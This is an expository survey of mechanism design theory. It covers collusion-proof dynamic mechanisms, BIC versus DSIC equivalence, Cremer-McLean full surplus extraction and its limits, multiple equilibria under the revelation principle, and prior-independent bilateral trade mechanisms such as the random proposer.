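Csóka's other objection concerns weakly dominated reports. A report is weakly dominated if some other report never does worse and sometimes does better. In his example, three agents choose between no investment, a small one and a big one. Agent 1 values the small investment at 10 or 20 and the big one at 20 or 32. Agent 2 values only the big one, at 5 or 10. Agent 3 has no private information and loses 10 from the small investment and 30 from the big one. The rule chooses no investment if agent 1's values are low, the small one if only agent 1's values are high, and the big one if agents 1 and 2 both have high values. Reporting high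 costs agent 1 an extra 15 and agent 2 an extra 4.

1. If agent 1's values are high, reporting high is best whatever agent 2 does.
2. Agent 2 can therefore expect a high report from agent 1 at least half the time, which makes it best to report a high value honestly.
3. Agent 1 can now expect a high report from agent 2 at least half the time. With low values, agent 1 loses nothing by reporting high, and gains if agent 2 exaggerates at all.
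4. Once agent 1 always reports high, agent 2 does too, even with a low value.

The group then always makes the big investment, which loses 5 in total when both agents' values are low.

The third step depends on a tie, and Csóka proves that honest reporting survives this kind of elimination whenever each combination of types has only one efficient decision. He thinks this is a weak defense, because a tiny change in payoffs can remove the tie. The objection is stronger for projects in which agents learn new information over time. In *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, Csóka, Liu and colleagues show that the elimination can leave only inefficient equilibria in two leading dynamic mechanisms, one of which extends AGV. Csóka raised the problem earlier in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2021), mainly for groups of three or more.

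Neither problem arises with the two neighbors. Suppose neighbor 2 always reports s, whatever their true value. Before learning their own value, an honest neighbor 1 expects a gain of (1 − s²)/4 from the decision and a payment of s²/4 − 1/12, which add up to 1/6 for any s. Since either neighbor can expect 1/6 by reporting honestly, each must expect at least that much in every equilibrium. The project can create at most 1/3 in expectation, so every equilibrium is efficient.

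With three or more agents, AGV gives no such guarantee because it charges the other agents equally for each report, even if the report affects them differently. In the example with values of −6 and 10, an honest agent who has not yet learned their own value expects 5 if the other two reports differ but only 1 if they are the same.

Csóka and his co-authors repair this by processing the reports one at a time. After each report, any other agent whose expected payoff rises pays the reporting agent the increase, and any whose expected payoff falls receives the decrease from the reporting agent. Suppose the reports are −6, −6 and 10, in that order. The first report lowers the other two agents' expected payoffs from 3 to 2.5, so agent 1 pays each of them 0.5. The second report rules the project out. This removes agent 1's expected loss of 1.5 and agent 3's expected gain of 2.5, so agent 2 receives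 1.5 from agent 1 and pays 2.5 to agent 3. The third report changes nothing for the others because the project is already ruled out.

Under these payments, an honest agent gets an average payoff of 3 whatever the others report. Since the total cannot exceed 9, no pair can gain at the expense of an honest third agent. But the guarantee applies before agents learn their types, so it does not make every type willing to take part. It also requires independent types and a designer who knows the prior. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka 2025) removes the need for a prior, but the guaranteed payoffs can be lower. In one problem of repeatedly allocating a single good, its mechanism achieves about 87 percent of the maximum.

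### When the weaker standard gains nothing

Suppose an outside fund gives each neighbor a fixed 1/12 and then runs the pivotal mechanism. Fixed payments do not affect incentives, so honest reporting is still a dominant strategy. The fund pays out 1/6 in total and collects 1/6 on average. A neighbor with value θ has an expected payoff of (θ + 1)²/4 − 1/6, the same as under the expected-externality mechanism.

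Manelli and Vincent (2010), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, proved that for any BIC auction there is a DSIC auction in which every type has the same average chance of winning and the same average payment. Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, extended the result to public projects, bilateral trade and other collective decisions. They showed that if types are independent and private, each type is a single number, and payoffs are linear in both the type and money, then for any BIC mechanism there is a DSIC mechanism that gives every type the same interim expected payoff and produces the same expected total surplus.

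The proof relies on the fact that BIC requires only that an agent's chance of a good outcome not fall, on average over the others' types, as their own type rises, while DSIC requires this for every list of the others' reports. Gershkov and colleagues illustrate the gap with two bidders whose values are low or high with equal probability. If the two values are the same, each bidder gets the object with probability 1/2, and if they differ, each gets it with probability 1/4. Every type then wins 3/8 of the time on average, which satisfies BIC. But against a rival with a low value, a bidder wins with probability 1/2 if their own value is low and 1/4 if it is high, so the rule is not DSIC.

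The designer can subtract ε from the probability of 1/2 in the first two cases and add it to the 1/4 in the others, which leaves every type's average at 3/8. The sum of the squared probabilities is smallest at ε = 1/8, where each bidder wins with probability 3/8 in every case, and that rule is DSIC.

The general proof follows the same method. Among all rules with the same averages, Gershkov and colleagues choose the one with the smallest expected sum of squares. If an agent's chance fell as their type rose for some reports by the others, it would have to rise for other reports, because the average never falls. Mixing the probabilities slightly in both cases would keep the averages and reduce the sum of squares, which contradicts the choice of rule. The payments follow from the payoff formula, applied separately for each list of the others' reports.

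The replacement can make quite different decisions from the original. In another of their examples, two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller sells to the higher bidder only if the values differ by at most some limit, say 0.5. When the rival's value is 0.2, a bidder with value 0.6 wins the object, but if the bidder's value is 0.9, the object stays unsold. In the DSIC replacement, each bidder wins with a probability equal to their value, up to a maximum of 0.5, regardless of the rival's report, so the object sometimes goes to the lower bidder. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) shows that with two agents and two alternatives, a DSIC replacement that never randomizes must make the same decisions as the original.

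If every type was willing to take part in the BIC mechanism, nobody regrets taking part in the DSIC replacement, even after learning all the reports. But the theorem preserves payments only on average, so a balanced budget does not carry over. In the driveway example, the fund pays out 1/6 whenever the two values have the same sign. If the values are 0.8 and −0.2, it takes in 0.2 and pays out 0.167. Somebody outside the pair has to absorb these deficits and surpluses, which never arise under the expected-externality mechanism. Under these conditions, a seller who cares only about average revenue therefore loses nothing by insisting on DSIC, but neighbors with no outside fund do. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026) examines when the two standards also guarantee a seller the same revenue under an unknown distribution.

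Gershkov and colleagues show that the equivalence can also fail when types are correlated or multidimensional, when values are interdependent, or when payoffs are not linear. The loss from requiring DSIC may be small. In their example with two identical objects and two bidders who value the first and second object differently, the best BIC mechanism earns 4.24 and the best DSIC mechanism 4.22.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, determined exactly how far the theorem extends when there are finitely many types and prizes and the types are independent. The equivalence holds in every such setting if and only if the value of prize x to type t has the form

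u(t, x) = M(t)·f(x) + m(t) + g(x).

Types may differ in how much they care about the prizes, through M(t), but must share the same scale f(x). Payoffs always have this form when there are only two prizes, such as a new driveway and an old one, but may not when there are three types and three prizes. In Whitmeyer's example, one type gains 1 from a first change and 2 from a second, while another type loses 1 from the first and gains 1 from the second. He constructs a BIC mechanism for two agents with an average surplus of 2/3, and proves that any DSIC mechanism that gives every type the same expected payoff has a surplus of at most 5/9. Payoffs chosen at random for at least three types and three prizes almost never have the required form, but payoffs in single-good auctions and yes-or-no projects with private values do.

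## Two bidders with correlated values: full extraction and a second equilibrium

In every case so far, one agent's value carried no information about another's. That is a strong assumption for a painting, since a bidder who loves it has some reason to think others will too. Correlated values are still private if learning a rival's value would not change a bidder's own.

When bidders' values are independent, bidders with high values keep part of the gain from trade, because the seller has to stop them from claiming lower values. Myerson's 1981 paper gives an example with correlated values in which they keep nothing, and the seller's average revenue equals the whole expected value of the painting. The same example has a second equilibrium, which the revelation principle does not rule out, in which the seller gives the painting away and pays the bidders 20 as well.

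### A sale and a side bet

Each of two risk-neutral bidders values the painting at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. A bidder of either type therefore thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other has the same value. The bidders report their values, and the seller applies these rules:

| Reports | Who gets the painting | Payments | Seller's revenue |
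|---|---|---|---|
| Both 100 | Either, by a coin toss | The winner pays 100 | 100 |
| One 100, one 10 | The bidder who reported 100 | The winner pays 100 and the loser pays 30 | 130 |
| Both 10 | Either, by a coin toss | The winner receives 5 and the loser receives 15 | −20 |

Myerson explains these rules as two separate transactions. The seller sells the painting to a highest bidder for the value that bidder reported. Anyone who reports 10 must also accept a side bet on the other bidder's report, receiving 15 if the other reports 10 and paying 30 if the other reports 100. When both report 10, the winner pays 10 for the painting and collects 15 on the bet, so the winner receives 5 on net.

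The bet is worth (2/3)·15 − (1/3)·30 = 0 to a bidder whose value is 10. For a bidder with value 100 who claims 10, the odds are reversed and the bet is worth (1/3)·15 − (2/3)·30 = −15. This lie also wins the painting for 10 with probability 1/6, when the other bidder reports 10 and the liar wins the coin toss. The profit is then 90, so the expected gain is 15, which the bet exactly cancels. A bidder with value 10 who claimed 100 would only overpay. Honesty is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and the mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC).

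The three rows of the table are equally likely when both bidders report honestly, so the seller earns (100 + 130 − 20)/3 = 70 on average. The higher of the two values is 10 one time in three and 100 otherwise, which also averages 70. Both types expect a payoff of zero, so they are just willing to take part, although a bidder with value 10 loses 30 a third of the time.

If the bidders' values were independent, the seller could not use such bets, because a bidder's own value would not affect the odds he assigns to the other's value. Myerson also calculates that if the seller can never pay a bidder, the highest expected revenue is 66.67, which the seller gets by charging 100 for the painting and keeping it when both reports are 10. The bets add only 3.33 to this, by letting the seller sell the painting in that case too.

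### The condition on beliefs

Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out exactly when a seller can do this. Let p(· | t) be the belief of a bidder with type t, meaning the probability that this bidder assigns to each combination of the others' types. The condition for Bayesian auctions is that no type's belief is a weighted average of the beliefs of that bidder's other types. In symbols, for every type t and every choice of weights cₛ ≥ 0,

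p(· | t) ≠ Σₛ≠ₜ cₛ · p(· | s).

When the condition holds, each type t has a bet on the others' reports that is worth zero on average to type t and loses money on average for every other type. Such a bet exists because a plane can separate a point from a convex set that doesn't contain it, and the bet's payoffs describe that plane. The seller then sells the painting to the highest bidder at the reported value, attaches the matching bet to each report, and raises the stakes until the average loss from lying exceeds any possible gain. An honest bidder still breaks even on the bet on average, however high the stakes.

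Suppose instead that a bidder has three possible types, who put the chance that the rival's value is low at 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3. The middle belief is the average of the other two, so any bet on the rival's value that is worth zero to the middle type is worth x to one outer type and −x to the other. If both outer types value the painting more than the middle type does, both are tempted to claim the middle type's value. No such bet can discourage both, so the seller has to leave at least one of them a profit.

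Cremer and McLean also covered auctions that are dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC). In Myerson's example, the seller can run a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the other bidder's report. This raises 40 on average and leaves a bidder with value 100 an expected profit of 30, all of it earned when the rival's value is 10. The seller then adds a fee that depends only on the rival's report: each bidder pays 60 if the rival reports 100 and receives 30 if the rival reports 10. The fee averages zero for a bidder with value 10 and 30 for a bidder with value 100, so it extracts all the remaining profit and raises revenue to 70. A bidder's own report doesn't affect their fee, so honest reporting is still a dominant strategy. Bidders have to commit to the fee before they learn the other's report.

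With a fixed number of types, almost every prior satisfies the condition, provided no bidder has more types than there are combinations of the others' types. Taken literally, this result implies that private information is nearly worthless to bidders. McAfee and Reny, who extended it to a continuum of types in 1992, wrote that such results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm".

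The result also extends to groups with no outside source of money. Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, add a condition called identifiability. It requires that whenever the pattern of reports differs from what the prior predicts, there is some agent, with some reported type, who could not have produced the pattern by lying alone. This agent can safely receive the money that the others lose on their bets. If both conditions hold, the designer can carry out any decision rule with a nonnegative expected total gain, keep the budget balanced, satisfy every type's participation constraint and divide the gain in any way. With at least three agents, and no agent with too many types, both conditions hold for nearly every prior. The impossibility of efficient trade between one buyer and one seller therefore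 depends on independence much more than is apparent from its proof, although the result for nearly every prior does not cover a pair of traders.

### Large stakes, small losses and collusion

The weaker the correlation, the larger the bets have to be. Keep the values at 10 and 100, each equally likely, and let q be the chance that the two bidders have the same value. To deter a bidder with value 100, the seller must make anyone who reports 10 pay

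45q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)

when the rival reports 100. This is 30 when q is 2/3 and 562 when q is 0.51. In the second case, someone who would pay at most 10 for a painting has to risk 562 for an almost even chance of winning 540. As q approaches 1/2, the stakes grow without limit. At exactly 1/2 the bets are useless, and the seller's best revenue drops from almost all of the expected value, which is then 77.50, to 75.

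A risk-averse bidder turns down a bet with an average value of zero. A bidder with little money cannot pay 562, and a court may not enforce the debt. According to Neeman's *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (2004), Cremer and McLean raised both problems. Jacques Robert later proved that when bidders are risk-averse or can lose only a limited amount, the seller's profit changes continuously with the prior. Bidders keep some profit when their values are independent, so they must also keep some when their values are nearly independent. In Myerson's example, if bidders could refuse any result that left them worse off, the seller would again earn at most 66.67.

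Collusion is also a problem, because each bidder's payment depends so heavily on the other's report. Laffont and Martimort proved a continuity result like Robert's for risk-neutral bidders with unlimited funds who can form a coalition. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) shows that full extraction also fails if payments can depend only on the bids, as they do in the most popular auctions.

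### People who share a belief but not a value

Neeman's own objection applies even to risk-neutral bidders who have plenty of money and never collude. The seller uses the bets to learn what a bidder believes, and infers the bidder's value from that belief. This works in Myerson's example because anyone who thinks the rival probably has a high value must have a high value too. But suppose a bidder knows that the painter is in fashion and does not care for the work. This bidder values the painting at 10 but thinks the rival's value is 100 with probability 2/3, just as a bidder with value 100 does. The bet that costs a liar 15 on average therefore costs this honest bidder 15 on average too.

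Heifetz and Neeman's *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (2006) gives a short proof that the problem has no solution. If the seller extracts everything, the unfashionable bidder expects a payoff of zero. This bidder must also win the painting with some positive probability P, since it is possible that nobody else values it more. A bidder with value 100 and the same belief can make the same report, and would then face the same payments with the same odds and win equally often, but gain 90 more from each win. The bidder with value 100 must therefore expect at least 90P from an honest report, which contradicts full extraction. Full extraction is possible only if almost every belief a bidder may hold goes with only one value.

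In Neeman's example, two people each value a public good at 0 or 1, with the same probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6 that Myerson used. If the values were independent and the cost were between 2/3 and 1, no voluntary scheme could always provide the good when it was worth its cost, because each person would leave the payment to the other. With correlated values, bets solve this problem completely. Neeman then adds a third type, who has the low value but the same belief as someone with the high value.

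The best mechanism still uses bets to reveal each person's beliefs at no cost. If only one person holds the high belief, that person alone decides whether to pay for the good, and does so efficiently. If both hold it, their values are independent once the designer knows their beliefs, and each is again tempted to leave the payment to the other. The resulting loss shrinks to zero as the third type becomes rarer. For larger groups, Neeman proves that if every belief is compatible with several values and the cost of the good grows in proportion to the group, the chance of providing it tends to zero as the group grows, however strong the correlation. Mailath and Postlewaite had proved this for independent values.

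Kosenok and Severinov defend the link between beliefs and values in the settings where economists most often assume it. A firm bidding for mineral rights has a private estimate of what is in the ground, which determines both its expected profit and its beliefs about what competitors have found. A firm's forecast of demand works the same way. These examples are convincing, but they are not quite about private values, because a firm that learned a competitor's geological estimate would revise its own valuation. When bidders differ only in taste, there is no particular reason for what they like to be tied to what they know about other people's tastes.

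Theorists have also debated whether priors that allow full extraction are typical or rare. Heifetz and Neeman consider families of priors that include every mixture of their members. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the bidders are in a situation, known to them but not to the seller, where their values are independent. The seller cannot extract the full surplus in that situation, so full extraction fails for the mixture. If a family contains even one prior for which full extraction fails, the priors that allow it are a negligible part of the family. *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design* (2009) reaches the same conclusion without mixtures, as long as the number of types is not fixed in advance.

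Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, reach the opposite conclusion using a topological definition of "typical". Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The generic possibility of full surplus extraction*, also find that full extraction is generically possible when there are very many types. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2022), in *Uncertainty and robustness of surplus extraction*, study a designer who knows only that each type's belief lies in some set, and find that full extraction is then neither generically possible nor generically impossible.

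The disagreement is mostly about how to measure the size of an infinite set, and it matters less to a seller than it may seem. Even when a prior rules out full extraction, the seller can sometimes take 99 percent of the gain. Other priors permit full extraction in principle, but only through enormous bets, because two types' beliefs differ very slightly. In most practical cases, the outcome depends on the limits on what bidders can lose.

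### When both bidders claim to be low

So far the bidders have reported honestly because each expected the other to do so. Myerson notes that his auction also has "an unfortunate second equilibrium", in which both always report a value of 10. The table gives a bidder's payoff against a rival who always reports 10, first under the original payments and then under Myerson's revised payments.

| Bidder's value and report | Original payments | Revised payments |
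|---|---|---|
| Value 10, reports 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Value 10, reports 100 | −90 | 10 |
| Value 100, reports 10 | 60 | 65 |
| Value 100, reports 100 | 0 | 100 |

Under the original payments, both types do best to report 10 if they expect the other bidder to do so. The seller then hands over the painting and pays out 20 every time, instead of earning 70 on average. Bidders prefer this equilibrium, because the low type expects 15 and the high type 60, instead of zero. They can reach it without a secret agreement. The seller's potential loss grows as the correlation weakens and the bets get larger. When q is 0.51, the seller loses about 1,070 in the second equilibrium.

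This is the problem that Hammond warned about: the revelation principle guarantees an honest equilibrium, but not that people will play it.

In this auction, Myerson solves the problem by changing the payments while keeping the rule for who gets the painting. If both bidders report 100, each pays 100, including the one who loses the coin toss. If only one reports 100, that bidder gets the painting for free and the other pays 40. If both report 10, each receives 15. The revenues in the three cases are 200, 40 and −30, which still average 70, and a bidder of either type still expects zero profit from reporting honestly.

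A bidder with value 10 now does better by reporting 10 whatever the rival reports. The rival of a bidder with value 100 therefore reports 10 with probability at least 1/3, the probability that the rival's value is 10. Reporting 100 is better for that bidder whenever this probability is above 2/9, so the second equilibrium disappears and only truthful reporting remains.

### A principle of optimism

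The seller could remove the bad equilibrium here without adding any new messages, but Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that this is not always possible. When a mechanism has several equilibria that are worth different amounts to the designer, the designer needs a way to assign it a single value. Whitmeyer allows almost any method that gives a number between the worst and best equilibrium payoffs and changes smoothly as the payoffs change, such as taking the worst payoff or the midpoint between the two. He proves that the designer can consider only truthful direct mechanisms in every possible environment, without losing anything, only if the designer judges every mechanism by its best equilibrium.

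Economists already knew that optimism is enough, since a direct mechanism can reproduce the best equilibrium of any other mechanism. Whitmeyer's new result is that optimism is also necessary, which he shows with a reporting game for two agents. Each agent's type is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other's, and each reports a type. The outcome is the pair of reports. Each agent gets 0 if both are honest or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. The designer gets 10 if both are honest, 0 if both lie and −5 if only one does.

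Each agent wants to do what the other does, so there is one equilibrium in which both are honest and another in which both lie. There are also equilibria in which each agent lies half the time, which give the designer 10/4 + 0/4 − 5/2 = 0. The designer's possible equilibrium payoffs are therefore 10 and 0. An optimistic designer values this mechanism at 10, a pessimistic one at 0, and one who takes the midpoint at 5.

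Now the designer allows one more message, C, which leads to outcomes that the first mechanism never produced. An agent's payoffs are as follows.

| Agent's choice | Other agent is honest | Other agent lies | Other agent sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

Sending the extra message C is better than lying whatever the other agent does, so neither agent lies. Once both agents know this, reporting honestly is better than sending C. Both therefore report honestly, and the designer gets 10 for certain. Neither agent ever sends C, which serves only to make lying unattractive.

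A direct mechanism cannot do the same. The designer gets 10 only if the outcome always matches the true types, so each agent's two types must send different reports. A direct mechanism has only two reports for each agent, which leaves none to serve as C. The mechanism must therefore be the original one, perhaps with the labels swapped, and it has the same bad equilibria. Direct mechanisms that come close to 10 have nearly the same set of equilibrium payoffs as the original. For any designer who is not a full optimist, Whitmeyer constructs an environment of this kind, usually with more types and more ways of lying, in which every direct mechanism is worse by at least some fixed amount. If the designer does not know the prior, the revelation principle requires even more.

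The values in this game are not private, since an agent's payoff depends on whether the other agent's report is true. An appendix gives a version with private values. Suppose each agent's type is 0 with probability 0.9. An honest agent gets −1 if the other reports 1, and a lying agent gets −1 if the other reports 0. Since most agents have type 0, a report of 0 usually comes from an honest agent and a report of 1 from a liar. If the other agent is honest, the expected payoff is −0.1 from honesty and −0.9 from lying. If the other lies, these figures are reversed. Honesty and lying are again both equilibria, and the extra message again removes the lying equilibrium.

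Economists had long known that replacing a mechanism with an equivalent direct one can add equilibria. Rafael Repullo drew attention to the problem in 1985, and in 1989 Palfrey and Srivastava gave an example of a rule that an indirect mechanism achieves in all its equilibria, although every equivalent direct mechanism also has equilibria with other outcomes. This literature studies full implementation, which requires every equilibrium to give the desired result. Matthew Jackson's 1991 work on Bayesian implementation centers on Bayesian monotonicity. This condition requires that, for any pattern of lies that would lead to the wrong outcome, the designer can offer some agent an alternative that is attractive if the others are lying in that way but not if they are honest. The message C is such an alternative because it pays 1 against a liar and −1/2 against an honest agent.

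Palfrey and Srivastava reached a more optimistic result for private values in their other 1989 paper, cited earlier for its definition of private values. If agents never send weakly dominated messages, a suitable mechanism can rule out the unwanted equilibria of nearly any BIC rule. Similarly, for auctions with independent types, d'Aspremont, Cremer and Gérard-Varet (2005) gave bidders extra messages so that every equilibrium brings the seller the same revenue as the one the seller chose. Whitmeyer adds an exact account of what a designer assumes by using only direct mechanisms.

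### Payments that leave only the honest equilibrium

The designer in the reporting game cannot use money. Whitmeyer also proves that with independent private values, payoffs linear in money and no limit on payments, the designer need not assume that players will choose the equilibrium she prefers. For any equilibrium of any mechanism in which every type is willing to take part, there is a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest and which gives the designer a payoff arbitrarily close to the original, with every type still willing to take part. The best that a designer can achieve is therefore the same under every method of judging mechanisms.

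The proof first mixes in a small probability of another mechanism in which honesty is strictly dominant. This makes honesty strictly better than lying, but it also causes the small loss. The proof then adds bets on whether the agents' reports match. Suppose there are two agents, each with two equally likely types, "low" and "high". The designer pays agent 1 K if the two reports match and collects K from agent 1 if they differ. Agent 2 has the opposite bet, with larger stakes of K².

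If the other agent is honest, their report is equally likely to be high or low, so the bet is worth nothing on average whichever type an agent reports. Honesty therefore remains an equilibrium, with the same average payments. If both agents always claim to be low, however, the reports always match and agent 2 loses K² every time. Agent 2 would then switch to "high", and agent 1 would want to switch too. When the stakes are high enough, each agent must make each report almost as often in any equilibrium as under honesty.

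Because values are private, each agent cares about how often the other reports each type, not about whether the reports are true. If the frequencies are nearly those of honest reports, honesty is strictly the best reply, just as it would be against an honest agent. In Whitmeyer's first reporting game, by contrast, two agents who always lie produce exactly the same frequencies as two who never do, so any payments based on reports that keep honesty an equilibrium also keep lying an equilibrium.

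The bets are free on average, but like those in Myerson's auction, they depend on the agents being risk-neutral, able to pay if they lose, and not colluding. With stakes of 100 and 10,000, two agents who agree always to give different reports would take 9,900 from the designer and could share it.

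## A trading platform that does not know the traders' prior

The bets in Myerson's auction work only if the seller knows exactly how the bidders' values are correlated. A marketplace such as eBay does not know this, and Hartline uses eBay as his main example of a designer who cannot know the prior. It applies one set of rules to cameras, concert tickets and antique maps, and the traders know their own market far better than it does. The seller of each item chooses an auction or a price, buyers bid or accept, and eBay takes a percentage of the sale.

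The proof of the revelation principle fails here because the designer needs the prior to work out which message each type would send. Suppose a camera is worth 40 to its seller, who can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If buyers' values are uniform between 0 and 100, the seller's best price is 70. If they are uniform between 0 and 200, it is 120. A platform that receives only the seller's value of 40 cannot determine which price to enter. Feng and Hartline (2018) point out in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)* that the proof's construction yields a different truthful mechanism for each prior, so it does not give the platform one set of rules.

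Robust mechanism design looks for rules that perform well even when the designer does not know the traders' prior. The economist Robert Wilson called for such rules in *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (1987), where he proposed a research program to find out whether familiar institutions, such as sealed-bid and oral double auctions, are as efficient as incentives allow across a wide range of markets.

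### What one truthful rule can guarantee

Suppose the platform uses a direct mechanism, in which traders report only their values, and wants honesty to be an equilibrium in every market. A mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) under every prior is also dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), because a prior can put all its weight on one pair of values, and an average over that prior is just the result for that pair. Hartline applies the same reasoning to the participation and budget constraints. If traders are willing to take part under every prior, no honest trader loses from a sale. If the platform breaks even under every prior, it never loses money on any pair of reports.

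*Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) showed that posted prices are essentially the only mechanisms that satisfy all of this and give both traders a dominant strategy. Someone sets a price in advance, and the sale goes ahead only if both traders agree to it. The price may be random, but it cannot depend on what the traders report. The 1987 proof needed technical conditions, which *Optimal robust bilateral trade* (Čopič and Ponsatí, 2015) removed.

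Čopič and Ponsatí give an example that at first seems to be an exception, but it gives each trader the same expected payoff as a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Both values lie in that range, and a mediator lets the traders deal at the midpoint of their reports, with probability equal to the difference between the reports. A uniformly drawn price falls between the two values with the same probability, and when it does, its average is the midpoint.

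One trader will often refuse a random price. If the camera is worth 0.50 to the seller and 0.51 to the buyer, a uniformly random price leads to a sale one time in a hundred. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, find a mechanism that sometimes keeps money and achieves higher average gains than any posted price. But Hartline proves that without a subsidy, no truthful direct mechanism can guarantee any positive fraction of the second-best gains from trade, the most that a designer who knew the prior could achieve.

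His proof uses the same doubling that makes efficient trade unaffordable. Suppose a mechanism lets the traders trade with probability at least 10 percent whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, and with probability exactly 10 percent when the seller's value is 40 and the buyer's is 90.

1. The buyer with value 90 could claim 41. Trade would still happen at least 10 percent of the time. The average price could not exceed 41, because a buyer whose value really was 41 must not lose. The lie is therefore worth at least 0.1 × 49 = 4.9, and honesty must pay at least as much.
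2. The seller could claim 89, so by the same reasoning the seller must also expect at least 4.9.
3. A 10 percent chance of trade creates only 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the platform would have to supply the other 4.8.

The same contradiction arises for any minimum above zero. Under every truthful mechanism, therefore, there are pairs of values at which worthwhile trade almost never happens. If the buyers and sellers in a market all have those values, a platform that knew the values could post a price between them and achieve all the gains from trade, while the truthful mechanism would achieve almost none.

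### A coin toss and an offer

In the random-proposer mechanism, the platform tosses a coin to choose one of the traders. That trader proposes a price, and the other accepts or refuses. The platform needs no prior, because the proposer uses their own knowledge of the market to choose the price. The buyer pays the seller directly, so the budget always balances.

Suppose both values are uniform between 0 and 1. A seller with value c asks for (1 + c)/2, and buyers with values above that accept. The average gain from trade with this seller is the integral of v − c from (1 + c)/2 to 1, which is 3(1 − c)²/8. Averaged over c, this is 1/8. The buyer's offers mirror the seller's and also yield 1/8, so the coin toss doesn't change the average. The mechanism achieves 89 percent of the second best, which is 9/64.

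A posted price of 1/2 also yields 1/8 in this market. The table gives the results when the platform keeps the same rules for a good whose values run from 0 to 100.

| Rule | Average gain, values 0 to 1 | Average gain, values 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Second best, redesigned for each market | 0.141 | 14.1 |
| Random proposer | 0.125 | 12.5 |
| Posted price of 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Posted price drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.25 |

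Brustle, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *Approximating Gains from Trade in Two-sided Markets via Simple Mechanisms*, proved that a mechanism of this kind achieves at least half of the second-best gains from trade for any two distributions, as long as the values are independent. Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer (2021), in *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism*, include a much shorter proof by Ilya Segal in a footnote.

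With only one buyer, the most profitable way to sell is to name a single price. A seller who proposes therefore earns at least as much on average as in any BIC, individually rational mechanism without a subsidy, including the second-best one. The same is true of a buyer who proposes. Let S and B be the two traders' average profits in the second-best mechanism. Its gains from trade are S + B, since the platform can hand any surplus back to the traders. The seller proposes half the time and then earns at least S, and the buyer proposes half the time and then earns at least B. The random-proposer mechanism therefore yields at least

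S/2 + B/2,

which is half of the second best. The proof leaves out whatever the other trader earns from accepting an offer. In the uniform case, the proposer earns 1/12 on average and the other trader earns 1/24, which is partly why the mechanism does so much better than half.

Babaioff and colleagues describe a market where the mechanism achieves little more than half the possible gain from trade. Suppose the seller's value is always 0, and the buyer's value is at least x with probability 1/x, for any x from 1 to 1,000. Every price from 1 to 1,000 earns the seller 1 on average, and a tiny change in the distribution makes 1,000 the best price. When the seller proposes that price, the good sells one time in a thousand, for an average gain of 1. When the buyer proposes, they offer 0 and always get the good, for an average gain of 7.9. The mechanism yields the average of the two, about 4.5,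 which is 56 percent of what a posted price of 1 would achieve. As the upper limit of 1,000 rises, this share falls toward one half.

The guarantee is weaker relative to the first best, which ignores incentives. Bei, Wu and Zhou proved in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (2026) that the random proposer achieves at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the first best. Babaioff and colleagues had found a case where it achieves just below 49.5 percent, and Hartline cites a later bound of about 46 percent, so the exact guarantee lies between about 37 and 46 percent.

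Hartline's guarantees hold in every equilibrium of the mechanism, but they require the traders to know the prior. A seller with value 0 who believes that buyers' values run from 0 to 100 asks for 50, and never sells if the values actually run from 0 to 40. Yamashita, in a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, gives anonymous online trading as an example of a market where the parties may not know each other very well. The random proposer therefore suits dealers in a specialized good better than strangers making a single sale.

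### The revelation gap

Feng and Hartline defined the revelation gap to measure what a designer loses by using only truthful direct mechanisms. The gap depends on the designer's goal, such as revenue or gains from trade, and on a family of possible priors. For each prior, a mechanism achieves some fraction of what a designer who knew that prior could achieve, and the mechanism's guarantee is the smallest of these fractions. If the best guarantee among truthful direct mechanisms is r and the best among all mechanisms is R, the revelation gap is 1 − r/R.

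In bilateral trade, r is 0 and R is at least 1/2, so the gap is 1, which Hartline calls total. He adds that mechanisms in which one side proposes are common in practice, on eBay and in house sales, while truthful direct mechanisms for such trades are not.

The gap is smaller in the other settings that economists have studied. Feng and Hartline began with bidders who each have the same known budget. The designer wants to maximize the winner's expected value, regardless of how much the bidders pay, and cannot give the bidders money. For a broad class of distributions, the best mechanism is an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid. Its rules are the same for every prior, because the bidders adjust their bids to the distribution. No truthful direct mechanism can guarantee more than 99 percent of what this auction achieves, and the best one they found guarantees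 1/e, or about 37 percent. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 63 percent.

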